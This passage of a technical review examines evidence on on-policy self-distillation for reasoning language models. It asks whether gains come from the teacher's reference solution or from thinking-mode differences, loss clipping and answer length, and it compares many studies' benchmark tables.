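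## The objection that the solution is not what produces the gains

OPSD's teacher sees the reference solution, but it also differs from the student in other ways. Zhao and colleagues ran the teacher with thinking mode on and the student with it off, and the teacher's prompt contains additional instructions. The student might therefore learn the teacher's style of reasoning and nothing from the solution. Zhao and colleagues compared OPSD with fine-tuning and GRPO, but those comparisons can't rule this out.

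With a frozen teacher, the per-token score is the sum of a part that comes from the solution and a part that doesn't involve it. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, make the same split when the teacher and student use different thinking modes, so the second part includes the effect of the teacher's mode. Suppose the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.1, while a teacher in thinking mode gives it 0.4 without the solution and 0.3 with it. The solution contributes −0.29 and the thinking mode +1.39, for a total of +1.10. The student therefore learns to write "Wait" more often, even though seeing the solution makes the teacher less likely to write it.

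When the teacher and student use the same mode, the second part starts at zero, so training without the solution should have no effect. When their modes differ, training can change the student even if the teacher sees only the problem.

### Training without the solution

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* tested the combinations of modes on Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B. The table gives avg@8 on four sets of competition problems, averaged over the three models. The teacher had the full solution in every row except the second.

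| Student in training | Teacher | Model in testing | Before | After | Change in answer length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking on | 53.5 | 56.2 | +8% |
| Thinking off | Thinking on, no solution | Thinking on | 53.5 | 55.4 | +11% |
| Thinking on | Thinking on | Thinking on | 53.5 | 50.7 | +18% |
| Thinking on | Thinking off | Thinking on | 53.5 | 36.6 | −26% |
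| Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking off | 15.8 | 19.6 | +155% |
| Thinking off | Thinking off | Thinking off | 15.8 | 15.2 | +144% |

The first row has the same combination of modes as the original OPSD experiments. Removing the solution lowered the score by only 0.8 points, while putting the student in thinking mode turned a gain of 2.7 points into a loss of 2.8. Almost all of the gain came from the 1.7B model, which rose from 34.0 percent to 40.8 with the solution and to 41.0 without it. The 4B model scored 63.0 with the solution and 60.9 without it, but this difference is less than one standard error if the sampling noise is at its maximum.

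OPSD also improved the smallest model most clearly in the original experiments, so the result undermines the best evidence that a student learns from the solution. Two other groups got similar results with Qwen3-1.7B. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) followed the original setup and measured a gain of 3.6 points over three competition tests with the solution and 4.1 without it. When they put the student in thinking mode as well as the teacher, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 49.2 percent, compared with 49.9 before training and 55.4 when only the teacher was in thinking mode.

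Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, used 384 test problems, many more than the competitions provide. For each training problem, they wrote several versions of the help given to the teacher, all with the same answer. After 100 updates, the student had gained 1.8 points with a teacher that saw only the problem, 2.4 with one that also saw the bare answer and 3.1 with one that saw a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point lead over the problem alone has a 95 percent interval from 0.2 to 2.4, but it isn't statistically significant after correction for the six versions they tested. The solution plausibly contributes a little here, but most of the gain occurs without it.

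The teacher's mode also affected how the students wrote. Before training, 32 percent of Qwen3-4B's answers with thinking mode off contained the word "wait". The share rose to 47 percent after training with a thinking teacher and fell to 18 percent after training with a non-thinking teacher, although both teachers had the solution.

Shrestha and Tessier measured how the student's log-probabilities changed over training and compared this change with the two parts of the score. With a thinking teacher and mathematics problems, the change resembled the part due to the thinking mode more than the part due to the solution at every model size. For Qwen3-8B, the cosine similarity was 0.60 with the thinking part and 0.38 with the solution part, where 1 means exactly the same direction. However, teacher prompts built from a different problem gave similar values, so much of this resemblance reflects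 general tendencies of the model rather than anything it learned about the problem.

### Another problem's solution

A second kind of control keeps the teacher's prompt long and mathematical but replaces the matching solution with one that can't help. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* ran this control on five Qwen3 and OLMo-3 models, using the same mode for teacher and student. The table gives the change in average avg@8, in points, for two limits on training rollout length.

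| Teacher's extra context | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Unrelated problem with its solution | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Correct answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

The matching solution was no better than an unrelated one with the longer rollouts and 1.6 points better with the shorter ones, a difference that could be noise. The bare answer was worse than an unrelated solution in both cases, even though only the bare answer contains information about the problem. An unrelated solution also changed the teacher's predictions a good deal. The forward KL between teacher and student was 0.054 with an unrelated solution, 0.108 with the matching one and 0.016 with the bare answer.

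Whether the answer was correct made little difference either. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0 to 39.9 percent when its teacher saw correct whole-number answers, and to between 40.8 and 42.2 percent when the teacher saw wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think lost between 4.6 and 6.6 points whether the answers were right or wrong.

Ichihara and colleagues developed On-Policy Self-Distillation from Other Problems, a method that shows the teacher the solution to a different problem as an example. The teacher's prompt states that the example is neither a solution nor a hint for the current problem. Each entry in the table is the avg@12 score averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. They tested the 1.7B model with thinking mode on and the other two models with it off.

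| | 1.7B, thinking teacher | 4B, non-thinking teacher | 8B, non-thinking teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 36.9 | 18.7 | 20.4 |
| Matching solution | 40.5 | 23.1 | 31.1 |
| Another problem's solution | 41.2 | 26.1 | 41.4 |
| Correct answer only | 39.4 | 15.3 | not tested |
| Problem only | 41.0 | 0.8 | not tested |

The other problem's solution did better than the matching one at all three sizes, and by more than 10 points at 8B. On the 4B model, a single algebra example used for every problem reached 28.5 percent, and a version of it with an error and a wrong final answer reached 29.6 percent. But physics examples and a worked solution to 1 + 1 did not work, reaching only 15.9 and 4.3 percent. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that the student learns from the way a substantial mathematical example changes the teacher's predictions. Each condition had one training run,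 so small differences between the examples mean little.

Shrestha and Tessier found the same pattern with non-thinking teachers trained on problems from NuminaMath, a large mathematics collection. On the same three tests, using another problem's solution led to higher scores than using the matching one: 58.6 versus 48.8 percent at 8B, 31.9 versus 22.2 at 4B, and 19.9 versus 10.1 at 1.7B. The mismatched solution had no such advantage when they trained and tested the two smaller models on science problems.

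### A possible fault in the loss

The runs in which the wrong solution did much better than the right one all had an extremely low cap on each vocabulary entry's contribution to the loss. The cap may explain the result, since it would be strange if a wrong solution were more instructive than the right one. Ichihara and colleagues used a cap of one millionth at 4B and one ten-millionth at 8B, and Shrestha and Tessier used one ten-millionth with all their non-thinking teachers. With caps this low, the reversal from the three-token example affects practically every token to which the teacher gives more probability than the student does.

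These students may therefore have trained against much of their teachers' advice. If so, a matching solution could do more harm than an unrelated one, because it produces better advice. Ichihara and colleagues used the ordinary cap of 0.05 for the 1.7B model, and the results with the two solutions were only 0.7 points apart. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* also used 0.05 and found no gain with thinking mode off for both teacher and student. But its learning rate was a fifth as high, so the cap isn't the only difference.

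The low cap could also explain why the 4B model collapsed to 0.8 percent with a teacher that saw only the problem. That teacher starts out identical to the student, so training should have left the student almost unchanged. Suppose both give two tokens a probability of 0.5, and a rounding error moves the student to 0.501 and 0.499. The entries in the forward KL are about −0.001 and +0.001, and the exact loss is slightly above zero, which pulls the student back. With a cap of one millionth, the positive entry nearly disappears and the loss is about −0.001. The loss keeps falling as the student moves away from the teacher, so training pushes the student further away. With a cap of 0.05, the loss would pull the student back unless the second token's probability fell below about 0.45.

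Shrestha and Tessier's measurements only partly support this explanation. With a non-thinking teacher and the matching solution, the 8B student's predictions moved away from the direction in which the solution had moved the teacher's (a cosine of −0.23), as expected if the student was trained against the teacher. The 1.7B student's did the same (−0.14), but the 4B student's moved toward it (+0.30). Repeating the comparison with an unclipped loss would be the obvious test. Until someone runs it, the large wins for unrelated solutions are poor evidence about what a correctly trained student can learn from a solution. The experiments with thinking teachers and ordinary caps don't have this problem, and they support the objection more strongly.

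### Where the matching solution helps

Defenders of OPSD can answer that the solution may still help even if the teacher's mode also produces a gain, and that the matching solution does better in some settings. In the cleanest test, Zhang, Chow and colleagues used a thinking teacher and replaced the matching text with text of the same length about another problem. Accuracy fell by 2.0 points when the text was a polished solution and by 2.2 when it was a list of steps. Both drops were significant after correcting for the two tests, but each comes from a single pair of training runs. The replacement text also included the other problem's answer, which could have misled the teacher and caused part of the drop.

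They also trained SmolLM3-3B, a small model from another family. After 50 updates, the student whose teacher saw a complete reasoning trace scored 2.0 points higher than the student whose teacher saw only the problem. After 100 updates, both students scored below the starting model. With thinking mode off, the student whose teacher saw the trace scored 10.6 points lower than the other at update 50, so the value of the solution depended on how the student was used.

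Shrestha and Tessier report the largest benefit. They trained students on NuminaMath with a thinking teacher and tested them with thinking mode off. The table averages the same three competition tests.

| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 9.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 |
| Teacher with the solution | 22.6 | 46.4 | 49.9 |
| Teacher with the problem only | 16.3 | 34.6 | 50.5 |

Showing the teacher the solution added nearly 12 points at 4B and 6 at 1.7B, but nothing at 8B. On science problems it gave no advantage at any size, and the 1.7B student did better when the teacher didn't see it. The comparison is also flawed because the informed teacher's prompt included an instruction to "explore different approaches" and to backtrack if something didn't work out, while the problem-only prompt didn't. Testing a thinking teacher with this instruction and another problem's solution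 would have shown how much the matching solution contributed.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found the opposite with the same combination of modes and the same limit of 1,024 tokens. After 20 updates, students whose teachers saw the solution were ahead by 1.0 to 1.9 points. After 100 updates, students whose teachers saw only the problem were ahead by 15.2 points at 4B and 8.6 at 8B, with no clear difference at 1.7B. When the same students were tested with thinking mode on, the differences were small and neither group was consistently ahead.

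The estimates of how much the solution helps the 4B model therefore differ by about 27 points. Qiu and Agarwal trained on OpenThoughts instead of NuminaMath and compared the students after a fixed number of updates, while Shrestha and Tessier compared each student's best checkpoint. Qiu and Agarwal's estimate is more reliable for their own setup because they averaged three runs per condition, while Shrestha and Tessier had one. Neither estimate is a good guide to the effect of training on other problems.

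The defenders' best evidence may come from a modified method, Purified OPSD. It reduces the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps the target close to what the initial model predicts from the problem. Qiu and Agarwal tested it with thinking mode on for both teacher and student, so a problem-only teacher would have produced no update. After 100 updates, Purified OPSD raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points across the three Qwen3 sizes, while ordinary OPSD lowered it by 1.9 to 3.6 points. With OLMo-3-7B-Think and the same loss for both methods, Purified OPSD raised accuracy from 55.8 to 58.5 percent, while ordinary OPSD lowered it to 52.4 percent.

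Here the gain can't come from a difference in thinking modes, but it could still come from having any worked solution in the prompt. A purified run with unrelated solutions would test this. Qiu and Agarwal also confirm that a teacher recovers from a student's errors more often when given the matching solution than when given another one, but they measure this in text the teacher writes, and OPSD uses only the teacher's scores.

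### New skill, recovered skill and longer answers

A higher score after training can mean that the student solves problems it could not solve before in any mode. It can also mean that the student uses an existing ability more reliably, or that it writes in a different style or at greater length. OPSD's promise of learning from unsolved problems depends on the first possibility.

Qwen3-1.7B improved mostly on problems it could already solve some of the time. Ichihara and colleagues sampled 48 answers to each of 90 competition problems with thinking mode on. The starting model never solved 22 of them. After OPSD, the student answered those 22 correctly in only three of 1,056 attempts. The count was the same when the teacher saw another problem's solution or no solution. About 70 percent of OPSD's total gain came from 23 problems that the starting model solved in 13 to 36 of its 48 attempts.

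A model that fails a problem with thinking mode off may be quite capable of solving it with thinking mode on. Zhang, Chow and colleagues found their largest gains on problems that the starting model had failed in four attempts with thinking mode off. With thinking mode on, that starting model already solved them 62 percent of the time. Training raised Shrestha and Tessier's 8B student from 19 to 50 percent with thinking mode off, but the starting model already scored 62.5 percent with it on. With thinking mode on, training added only about 2 points, whether or not the teacher had seen the solution.

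Qiu and Agarwal call this reasoning arbitrage, meaning that a thinking teacher improves the answers the same model gives without thinking. This is useful because non-thinking answers are usually shorter and take less compute to generate, and the improvement may not require any solutions. It does require a model with two modes, one of which reasons better than the other, so a model that always thinks has no stronger mode to learn from.

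Training may not even recover most of the ability that a model shows with thinking mode on. Qiu and Agarwal trained models on small sets of problems that the models had failed in sixteen checked attempts with thinking mode off, going through each set about sixteen times. The trained models solved these problems in only 3 to 7 percent of attempts with thinking mode off, compared with 62 to 78 percent with it on. Each set contained 11 to 60 problems, so training lasted only about 6 to 30 updates, and longer training might have recovered more.

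Changes in length explain some of the remaining differences. When Zhang, Chow and colleagues tested their Qwen students with thinking mode off, students whose teacher saw only the problem scored 10.8 points higher than those whose teacher saw the complete trace. The higher-scoring students also wrote longer answers, and when the researchers graded only the first 4,096 tokens of each answer, the order reversed. The problem-only students had learned to work for longer, which helps only if the user allows enough tokens.

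Length alone doesn't produce accuracy, however. In the experiments with different thinking modes, non-thinking students wrote about two and a half times as much after training with either kind of teacher. Their accuracy rose 3.8 points with a thinking teacher and fell 0.6 with a non-thinking one. After training with the thinking teacher, their answers averaged 14,100 tokens, not far from the 18,000 of the untrained models in thinking mode, but only 19.6 percent were correct, compared with 53.5 percent for those models.

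## Whether the signal falls on the tokens where reasoning goes wrong

The case for dense scores depends heavily on where the teacher disagrees with the student. If one bad step ruins an attempt, good credit assignment should give that step a low score. But an informed teacher also disagrees about wording, format and choice of method, and training pushes the student toward the teacher on all of these. Hossain and colleagues estimated that for Qwen3-1.7B, switching the teacher to thinking mode accounted for 55 percent of the KL between student and teacher, and the content of the solution for only 30 percent. For the 4B model, the solution's share was 17 percent. Even the disagreement that comes from the solution's content may be unrelated to any mistake by the student.

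### The position of greatest disagreement

*Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* identified the token in each programming attempt where teacher and student disagreed most. In 45 to 71 percent of cases, this token was in text unrelated to the program's logic, such as comments. It was the main cause of the failure in only 1.1 to 8.9 percent of cases.

*TISD* (2026) reports matching figures. It used SDPO, so the teacher saw a successful attempt at the same problem or, if there was none, the error message. In failed attempts by three Qwen3 models, the position of greatest disagreement accounted for 9 to 20 percent of the attempt's total KL. GPT-5.4 classified the tokens at these positions. For the 8B model, 70 percent were outside the code and 12 percent were part of the algorithm.

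The 70 percent figure is close to chance, because 65 percent of randomly chosen positions were also outside the code. Text outside the code includes the reasoning that the model writes before its program, where a real mistake can occur. But 20 percent of random positions were part of the algorithm, so the greatest disagreement fell there only about half as often as chance would predict. The low share of positions that caused the failure is stronger evidence that the signal misses the error.

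### What one different token can do

*TISD* also replaced the student's token at this position with the teacher's preferred token. With the rest of the attempt unchanged, this fixed at most 1.7 percent of the failed programs. The table shows the percentage that succeeded when the student or the teacher wrote a new ending.

| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's token, teacher writes the rest | 7.9 | 10.5 | 13.3 |
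| Teacher's token, student writes the rest | 1.5 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| Student's own token, student writes the rest | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

For the 8B model, one token from the teacher raised the number of successes from 3 to 18 out of 181 failed attempts. The teacher could solve 24 of these attempts by writing the whole ending, and the student solved 17 of those 24. The exact rates are uncertain because the 181 attempts come from only 27 problems. The smaller models gained almost nothing. On science questions, the teacher's token also raised the student's success rate on failed attempts, from 24.4 to 39.4 percent.

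A token can help without correcting a mistake. In one example, the task was to count equally spaced letters at positions *i*, *j* and *k*. The student began to calculate *j* as half of *i* + *k*, but didn't check that the sum was even. Where the student had chosen *j*, the teacher preferred *k*. Continuing from *k*, the student calculated *k* = 2*j* − *i*, which is always a whole number and so needs no check. The original choice of *j* wasn't an error, because that method works if the check is included.

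*Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* suggests that this kind of steering may explain why SDPO can outperform GRPO. But ordinary SDPO scores only the student's original text, not the better ending that the teacher's token could have produced. The method in *TISD* inserts the token, lets the student write a new ending and trains on the result. It beat SDPO by an average of only 1.2 points on programming.

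### Comparing each update with the chance of success

A more general test is whether the teacher's update at each position makes the student more likely to succeed. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, define an ideal update for this comparison. Let *p*ₛ(*v*) be the student's probability for token *v*, *S*ᵥ its chance of reaching the correct answer after that token, and *u*ᵥ the per-token score. The ideal change to each token's logit and the change from the reverse KL are

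$$g^{\text{ideal}}_v = p_s(v)\,(S_v - \bar S), \qquad g^{\text{teacher}}_v = p_s(v)\,(u_v - \bar u)$$

where the bars are averages weighted by the student's probabilities. The alignment is the cosine similarity between these two sets of changes, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions.

In the earlier three-token example, the teacher lowers A and raises B. If the student succeeds 60 percent of the time after B and 30 percent after A or C, the alignment is +0.98. Swapping the success rates for A and B changes the alignment to −0.99, although the teacher's scores stay the same. A variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the length of the attempt follows the ideal update on average, so alignment also measures how well the teacher's scores match what the student would eventually learn from an outcome reward.

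Measuring the chance of success after each token takes very many attempts. Armandpour and colleagues sampled 200 attempts per question, then 45,000 to 200,000 more from selected positions. They did this for Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7B on reading-comprehension and general-knowledge questions. The teachers were five informed self-teachers and three larger models.

On the reading questions, the average alignment was only about +0.03, with a standard deviation above 0.8. When two tokens compete at a position, each update raises one and lowers the other, so the alignment is close to either +1 or −1. The low average therefore means the teacher pushed in the right direction only slightly more than half the time, between 50 and 53 percent for individual teachers. The size of the disagreement hardly predicted whether the push was helpful, with correlations below 0.05.

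Sampling noise probably makes the teachers look worse than they are. A success rate near 50 percent, measured from 20 to 100 attempts, has a standard error of 5 to 11 percentage points. If two tokens have similar chances of success, noise can easily make the worse one look better. Weighting positions by how much the choice mattered raised the alignment, but only to 0.12 for the best teacher on the reading questions.

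### Why the advice is better on failed attempts

Alignment was higher on attempts that ended in a wrong answer. On the reading questions, it was 0.044 on wrong attempts and 0.011 on correct ones for the 0.6B model, and 0.058 and 0.001 for the 1.7B model. Armandpour and colleagues explain that on a failing path, the ideal update moves the student away from its current choices, and so does a teacher that favors successful tokens. On a successful path, most of the student's choices already lead to the answer, so more of its disagreements with the teacher are about things that don't matter.

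In OPSD, the teacher's signal may be weaker on failed attempts, where its advice is better, than on correct ones. Hossain and colleagues measured an average KL of 0.181 on failed attempts and 0.274 on correct ones with Qwen3-1.7B. The two research groups used different tasks and teacher prompts, so a single experiment should test both findings.

If only about half of the updates help, one option is to discard the others. Armandpour and colleagues calculated that keeping only the positions with positive alignment would make the average signal 10 to 15 times stronger. The calculation doesn't show how to choose tokens, because removing the negative values from any set of numbers raises its average. Suppose the alignment is +1 at 51.5 percent of positions and −1 at the rest, entirely by chance. The average is 0.03, and keeping only the positive values raises it to 1, a 33-fold increase.

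Armandpour and colleagues did not train a model on the selected tokens. They call the calculation an oracle analysis because the alignment wouldn't be available during training, and estimating it took them tens of thousands of attempts per question. Qiu and Agarwal found a similar obstacle when they studied 135 branching points with Qwen3-4B. Choosing in hindsight between the token favored by the student and the one favored by the training target would have raised the success rate by an estimated 11.3 points. But a model trained to predict the better choice had an AUC of 0.452 on new cases, slightly worse than guessing.

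The size of the disagreement between teacher and student isn't an adequate guide to where reasoning goes wrong. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) warns that selecting tokens this way can overemphasize harmful ones that both models consider improbable. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) gives a more encouraging example, in which the teacher's scores pick out tokens relevant to a mistake, but one example doesn't establish how often this happens. The method's training first collects successful revisions of the model's own answers, which may make its teacher better at finding such tokens than an untrained one.

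### Recovering from an error without finding it

Experiments in which the teacher continues the student's text suggest that when its scores miss errors, the cause isn't a failure to understand the solution. Hossain and colleagues cut off failed attempts at points between 10 and 90 percent of their length and had the model finish them, varying the information in its prompt. The table gives the percentage that reached the correct answer.

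| Extra context | 1.7B | 4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the student) | 37 | 50 |
| Teacher's prompt with the solution left blank | 37 | 41 |
| Another problem's solution | 32 | 37 |
| Final answer only | 61 | 59 |
| Solution with the answer removed | 59 | 57 |
| Full solution | 77 | 67 |

The teacher recovered much more often with the matching solution than with a blank or unrelated one, so it used the solution's content. On attempts that had succeeded anyway, the full solution raised the 1.7B model's success rate only from 95 to 99 percent.

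Much of the teacher's advantage came from knowing the answer. Removing the answer from its usual place sometimes left it visible elsewhere in the solution. On problems where it was completely hidden, the teacher led the student by 13 points at 1.7B but only 1 point at 4B. The teacher's prompt format lowered the 4B model's performance, so the 1-point lead may understate how much the reasoning helped.

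Qiu and Agarwal tested different uses of the solution separately. To test recovery, they had GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 locate the first mathematical error in each attempt, and the teacher continued from just after it. To test the choice of branch, they had the student write four continuations from just before an error. They then chose one continuation by the student's own log-probability and one by the average per-token score, and measured how often each method's choice led to a correct answer. The table gives success rates in percent.

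| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solving hard problems, without the solution | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Solving hard problems, with the solution | 40.5 | 64.2 | 58.6 |
| Recovering from an error, without the solution | 48.5 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Recovering from an error, with the solution | 74.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| Branch preferred by the student | 57.4 | 73.7 | 80.5 |
| Branch preferred by the per-token score | 63.1 | 74.3 | 79.3 |

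Including the solution in the prompt greatly improved solving and recovery, although the responses to a third of the newly solved hard problems closely reproduced it. But using the per-token score to choose between branches gave a better branch only with the smallest model. Of the three tests, the branch test is the closest to what OPSD does, because in both the teacher scores text that the student wrote.

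They also asked the teacher whether a partial attempt was correct so far. With the solution in its prompt, it flagged only 13.0 to 25.5 percent of the partial attempts that contained an error. At 4B and 8B, it flagged fewer than it did without the solution. Some settings produced many unreadable replies, which the program counted as wrong, but these can't account for most of the misses. A teacher's probabilities might reflect an error that it fails to identify when asked, which is why the weak branch results matter.

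A teacher can recover from an error without giving it a low score, because it may detect the problem only as it continues the solution. Suppose the student needs 7 × 8 + 1 and writes 7 × 8 = 54. The reference solution gets 57 another way and never calculates 7 × 8, so the teacher may assign "54" about the same probability as the student did, which makes the score at the mistake close to zero. If the teacher continues, it gets 55, which doesn't match the 57 in its prompt, and it can go back and fix the multiplication.

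OPSD might still teach the student to recover from mistakes here. After the student writes 55, the teacher may give a high probability to "wait", and the full-vocabulary loss would train the student to write it. This wouldn't make the wrong multiplication less likely, and the student can recover only if it can detect that 55 may be wrong without seeing the 57.

Telling the teacher where the error is may not be enough either. In a small pilot, Qiu and Agarwal had GPT-5.6-Sol mark each error and write an instruction for repairing it, then trained the student on the teacher's corrections. The student got better at predicting such corrections but recovered from errors less often than a student trained with ordinary OPSD. The test had only 20 to 25 new problems per model, and the models already solved most of them.

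### When the student's text is far from the solution

The teacher's signal may also get worse as the student's text moves away from the reference solution. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, measured how often the teacher's most likely token matched the next token of the reference. When the preceding text came from the reference, the tokens matched 78.0 percent of the time for Qwen3-1.7B and 80.4 percent for Qwen3-4B. When it came from the student, the rates fell to 3.0 and 6.5 percent.

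This drop exaggerates the problem because the test compares tokens at the same position. If the student begins with one extra word, every later token shifts, and the teacher's predictions will no longer match the reference even if they are sensible. Yang and colleagues reject training the student on reference tokens after its own text for a similar reason, since the reference token may no longer be the right continuation.

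Their second experiment avoids the shift by replacing some of the reference's tokens with random ones and leaving the rest in place. The teacher's accuracy fell steadily, from 80.4 percent with no replacements to 3.8 percent when every preceding token was random. This shows that bad preceding text can lower the teacher's accuracy even when the solution is in its prompt. But random tokens are much stranger than a student's wrong multiplication, and the recovery experiments show that a teacher can often handle ordinary mistakes.

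In attempts by a partly trained student, the teacher matched 20.5 percent of the later reference tokens when the student departed from the reference early and 82.7 percent when it departed near the end. An early departure leaves more room for both real errors and harmless differences, so this comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

### Early and late positions

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* tested the effect of token position by training on 256 tokens from different parts of the student's rollouts. Training on the first 256 gave the highest accuracy and the shortest answers. Training on the last 256 tokens of rollouts limited to 1,024 tokens was worst, lowering accuracy by 1.0 point and making answers 20 percent longer. Training on tokens spread evenly across the rollout made answers 18 percent longer.

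These results agree with the original OPSD experiments, where longer rollouts brought no consistent improvement. Longer rollouts contain more scored tokens, but *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that different positions can produce nearly the same update, so the number of scored tokens can greatly overstate how much there is to learn.

Early positions may work better because they determine the student's approach, as Zhao and colleagues suggested, rather than because errors occur there. The choice between *j* and *k* is an example. Armandpour and colleagues found almost no relationship between a token's position and its alignment. The correlation was about +0.04 for the 0.6B model on short questions, near zero for the 1.7B model on the reading questions and slightly negative on hard AIME problems. Early tokens may therefore influence the attempt more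 without receiving a more reliable signal.

### Training only on attempts that succeeded

If OPSD works mainly by correcting errors, it should need failed attempts to train on. OASIS, a method from Hossain and colleagues, trains almost entirely on attempts that reach a correct answer. The student makes eight attempts at each problem, and the teacher scores the shortest one with a correct answer. The teacher usually sees one of the failed attempts instead of a reference solution. The table gives the average gain in points over the starting model on AIME24, AIME25 and HMMT25.

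| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPSD | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| OASIS | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

OASIS did at least as well at every size, though its lead at 1.7B is small enough to be noise and each model had one training run. It also generated about 16 times as many tokens as OPSD at 1.7B. Since OASIS trains on correct attempts and has no reference solution, its gains can't come mainly from marking fatal errors. The teacher's thinking mode could explain some of the gains, as in the experiments without a solution. Choosing short, complete attempts may also help, because most of OPSD's training attempts stop before reaching an answer.

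*TISD* found the opposite in programming. When SDPO trained Qwen3-1.7B on both successful and failed attempts, accuracy reached 48.0 percent, compared with 37.2 percent when it used only the successful ones. At the start of training, 202 of the model's 256 attempts failed, so leaving them out discarded most of the data.

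## How much of the solution to show the teacher

OPSD's teacher reads a complete worked solution, but a developer could show the teacher less of it, or have another model rewrite it to fit the student's attempt. Suppose four bags with the same number of coins in each, plus 3 loose coins, make 31 coins, and the student has to find how many are in each bag. The student gets only the last step wrong, writing "Let n be the number of coins in each bag. Then 4n + 3 = 31, so n = 8."

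| Form of context | What the teacher might read |
| --- | --- |
| Bare answer | 7 |
| Full solution | Take away the loose coins, which leaves 28. Divide by 4 to get 7. |
| Partial solution | Take away the loose coins, which leaves 28. |
| Plan, or hints without the working | Remove the loose coins, then share the rest among the bags. |
| Aligned critique | Let n be the number of coins in each bag. Then 4n + 3 = 31, so n = 7. |

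A developer can prepare all of these in advance except the critique, which depends on what the student wrote.

### A critique that keeps the student's correct steps

Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared the aligned critique with the full solution in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with OPSD's usual combination of thinking modes but without the cap on the loss, so reversed updates can't have affected the result. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the critiques after reading the problem, the reference solution and the student's attempt. When an attempt reached a wrong answer, QwQ-32B copied the steps before the first error, replaced the wrong step with a correct one in the student's notation, and continued to the right answer.

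The training set had 282 problems that the untrained model solved in fewer than 5 of 16 attempts, and the test set had 30 more of the same kind. The table gives percentages over 12 attempts per problem, using the best checkpoint for each measure.

| | GRPO | Full solution | Aligned critique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean accuracy (avg@12) | 19.7 | 30.6 | 35.8 |
| Most common answer is correct | 26.7 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
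| Solved at least once (pass@12) | 76.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

The critique's mean accuracy was 5.27 points higher than the full solution's and 16.11 points higher than GRPO's. The lead over the full solution is fewer than two of the thirty problems, or about one and a half standard errors if the sampling noise is at its maximum. Kara and Ersoy also used the test problems to choose the checkpoints. The lead over GRPO is too large to be sampling noise, but GRPO used only an eighth as many problems per update because Kara and Ersoy matched the methods by the amount of text generated.

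The critic's own ability may also have helped. A run in which QwQ-32B wrote a solution without seeing the attempt would show how much of the gain comes from following the student's steps.

### Why the critique singles out the wrong token

A language model tends to repeat text already in its prompt. In the coin problem, the full solution begins with "Take away", so a teacher given that solution may assign a lower probability to the student's "Let". A teacher given the critique assigns "Let" a high probability, because the critique also begins with "Let". The probabilities below are invented to show the effect.

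| Student's token | Student | Teacher with full solution | Score | Teacher with critique | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Let" (correct) | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.69 | 0.95 | +0.46 |
| "+" (correct) | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.34 | 0.97 | +0.33 |
| "8" (wrong) | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 | 0.02 | −3.00 |

With the unclipped forward KL, training lowers the logit of every token with a negative score. It therefore lowers the logits of all three tokens when the teacher sees the full solution, but only that of the mistake when the teacher sees the critique.

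Kara and Ersoy show this pattern in individual attempts. In one fully correct attempt, showing the teacher the full solution produced negative scores at almost every token, while showing it the critique produced positive scores throughout. But when an attempt ran out of tokens after an unpromising start, the critic had to write most of the solution, and the scores were similar to those from the full solution.

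The scores depend on what the critic copies. When it declared an attempt correct without reproducing the steps, the scores on those correct steps turned negative. When it copied the wrong step and then corrected it, the scores were overwhelmingly positive, so training would have reinforced the error. Kara and Ersoy suggest that the cause is induction heads, which are parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed it. They did not test this explanation, but it fits Hübotter and colleagues' finding that a teacher shown the student's failed attempt tends to repeat it.

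The positive scores therefore reflect the critic's judgment of the steps, not the teacher's. The critic makes that judgment when it decides what to copy, and scoring turns it into a number for each token. If the critic copies a mistake it missed, training will reinforce it. Copying also strengthens choices the student has already made, which may be why the critique's lead over the full solution was 13 points when measured by the most common answer but only 3 when measured by problems solved at least once.

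Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested the difference on hundreds of wrong attempts at logic puzzles and mathematics problems, in which other models had marked the errors. They compared the teacher's signal just after the first error with its signal after correct sentences in the same attempt. To isolate the effect of the content, they subtracted the teacher's signal when it was shown a solution or critique for a different problem.

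The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B. The unit is the standard deviation of the signal over the correct parts of each attempt. A positive shift means the teacher's predictions changed more after the error than elsewhere. A negative correction means the context lowered the probability of what the student wrote next.

| | Puzzles | Easier mathematics | Harder mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
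| Shift, full solution | −0.17 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| Shift, critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | +0.99 | +0.78 |
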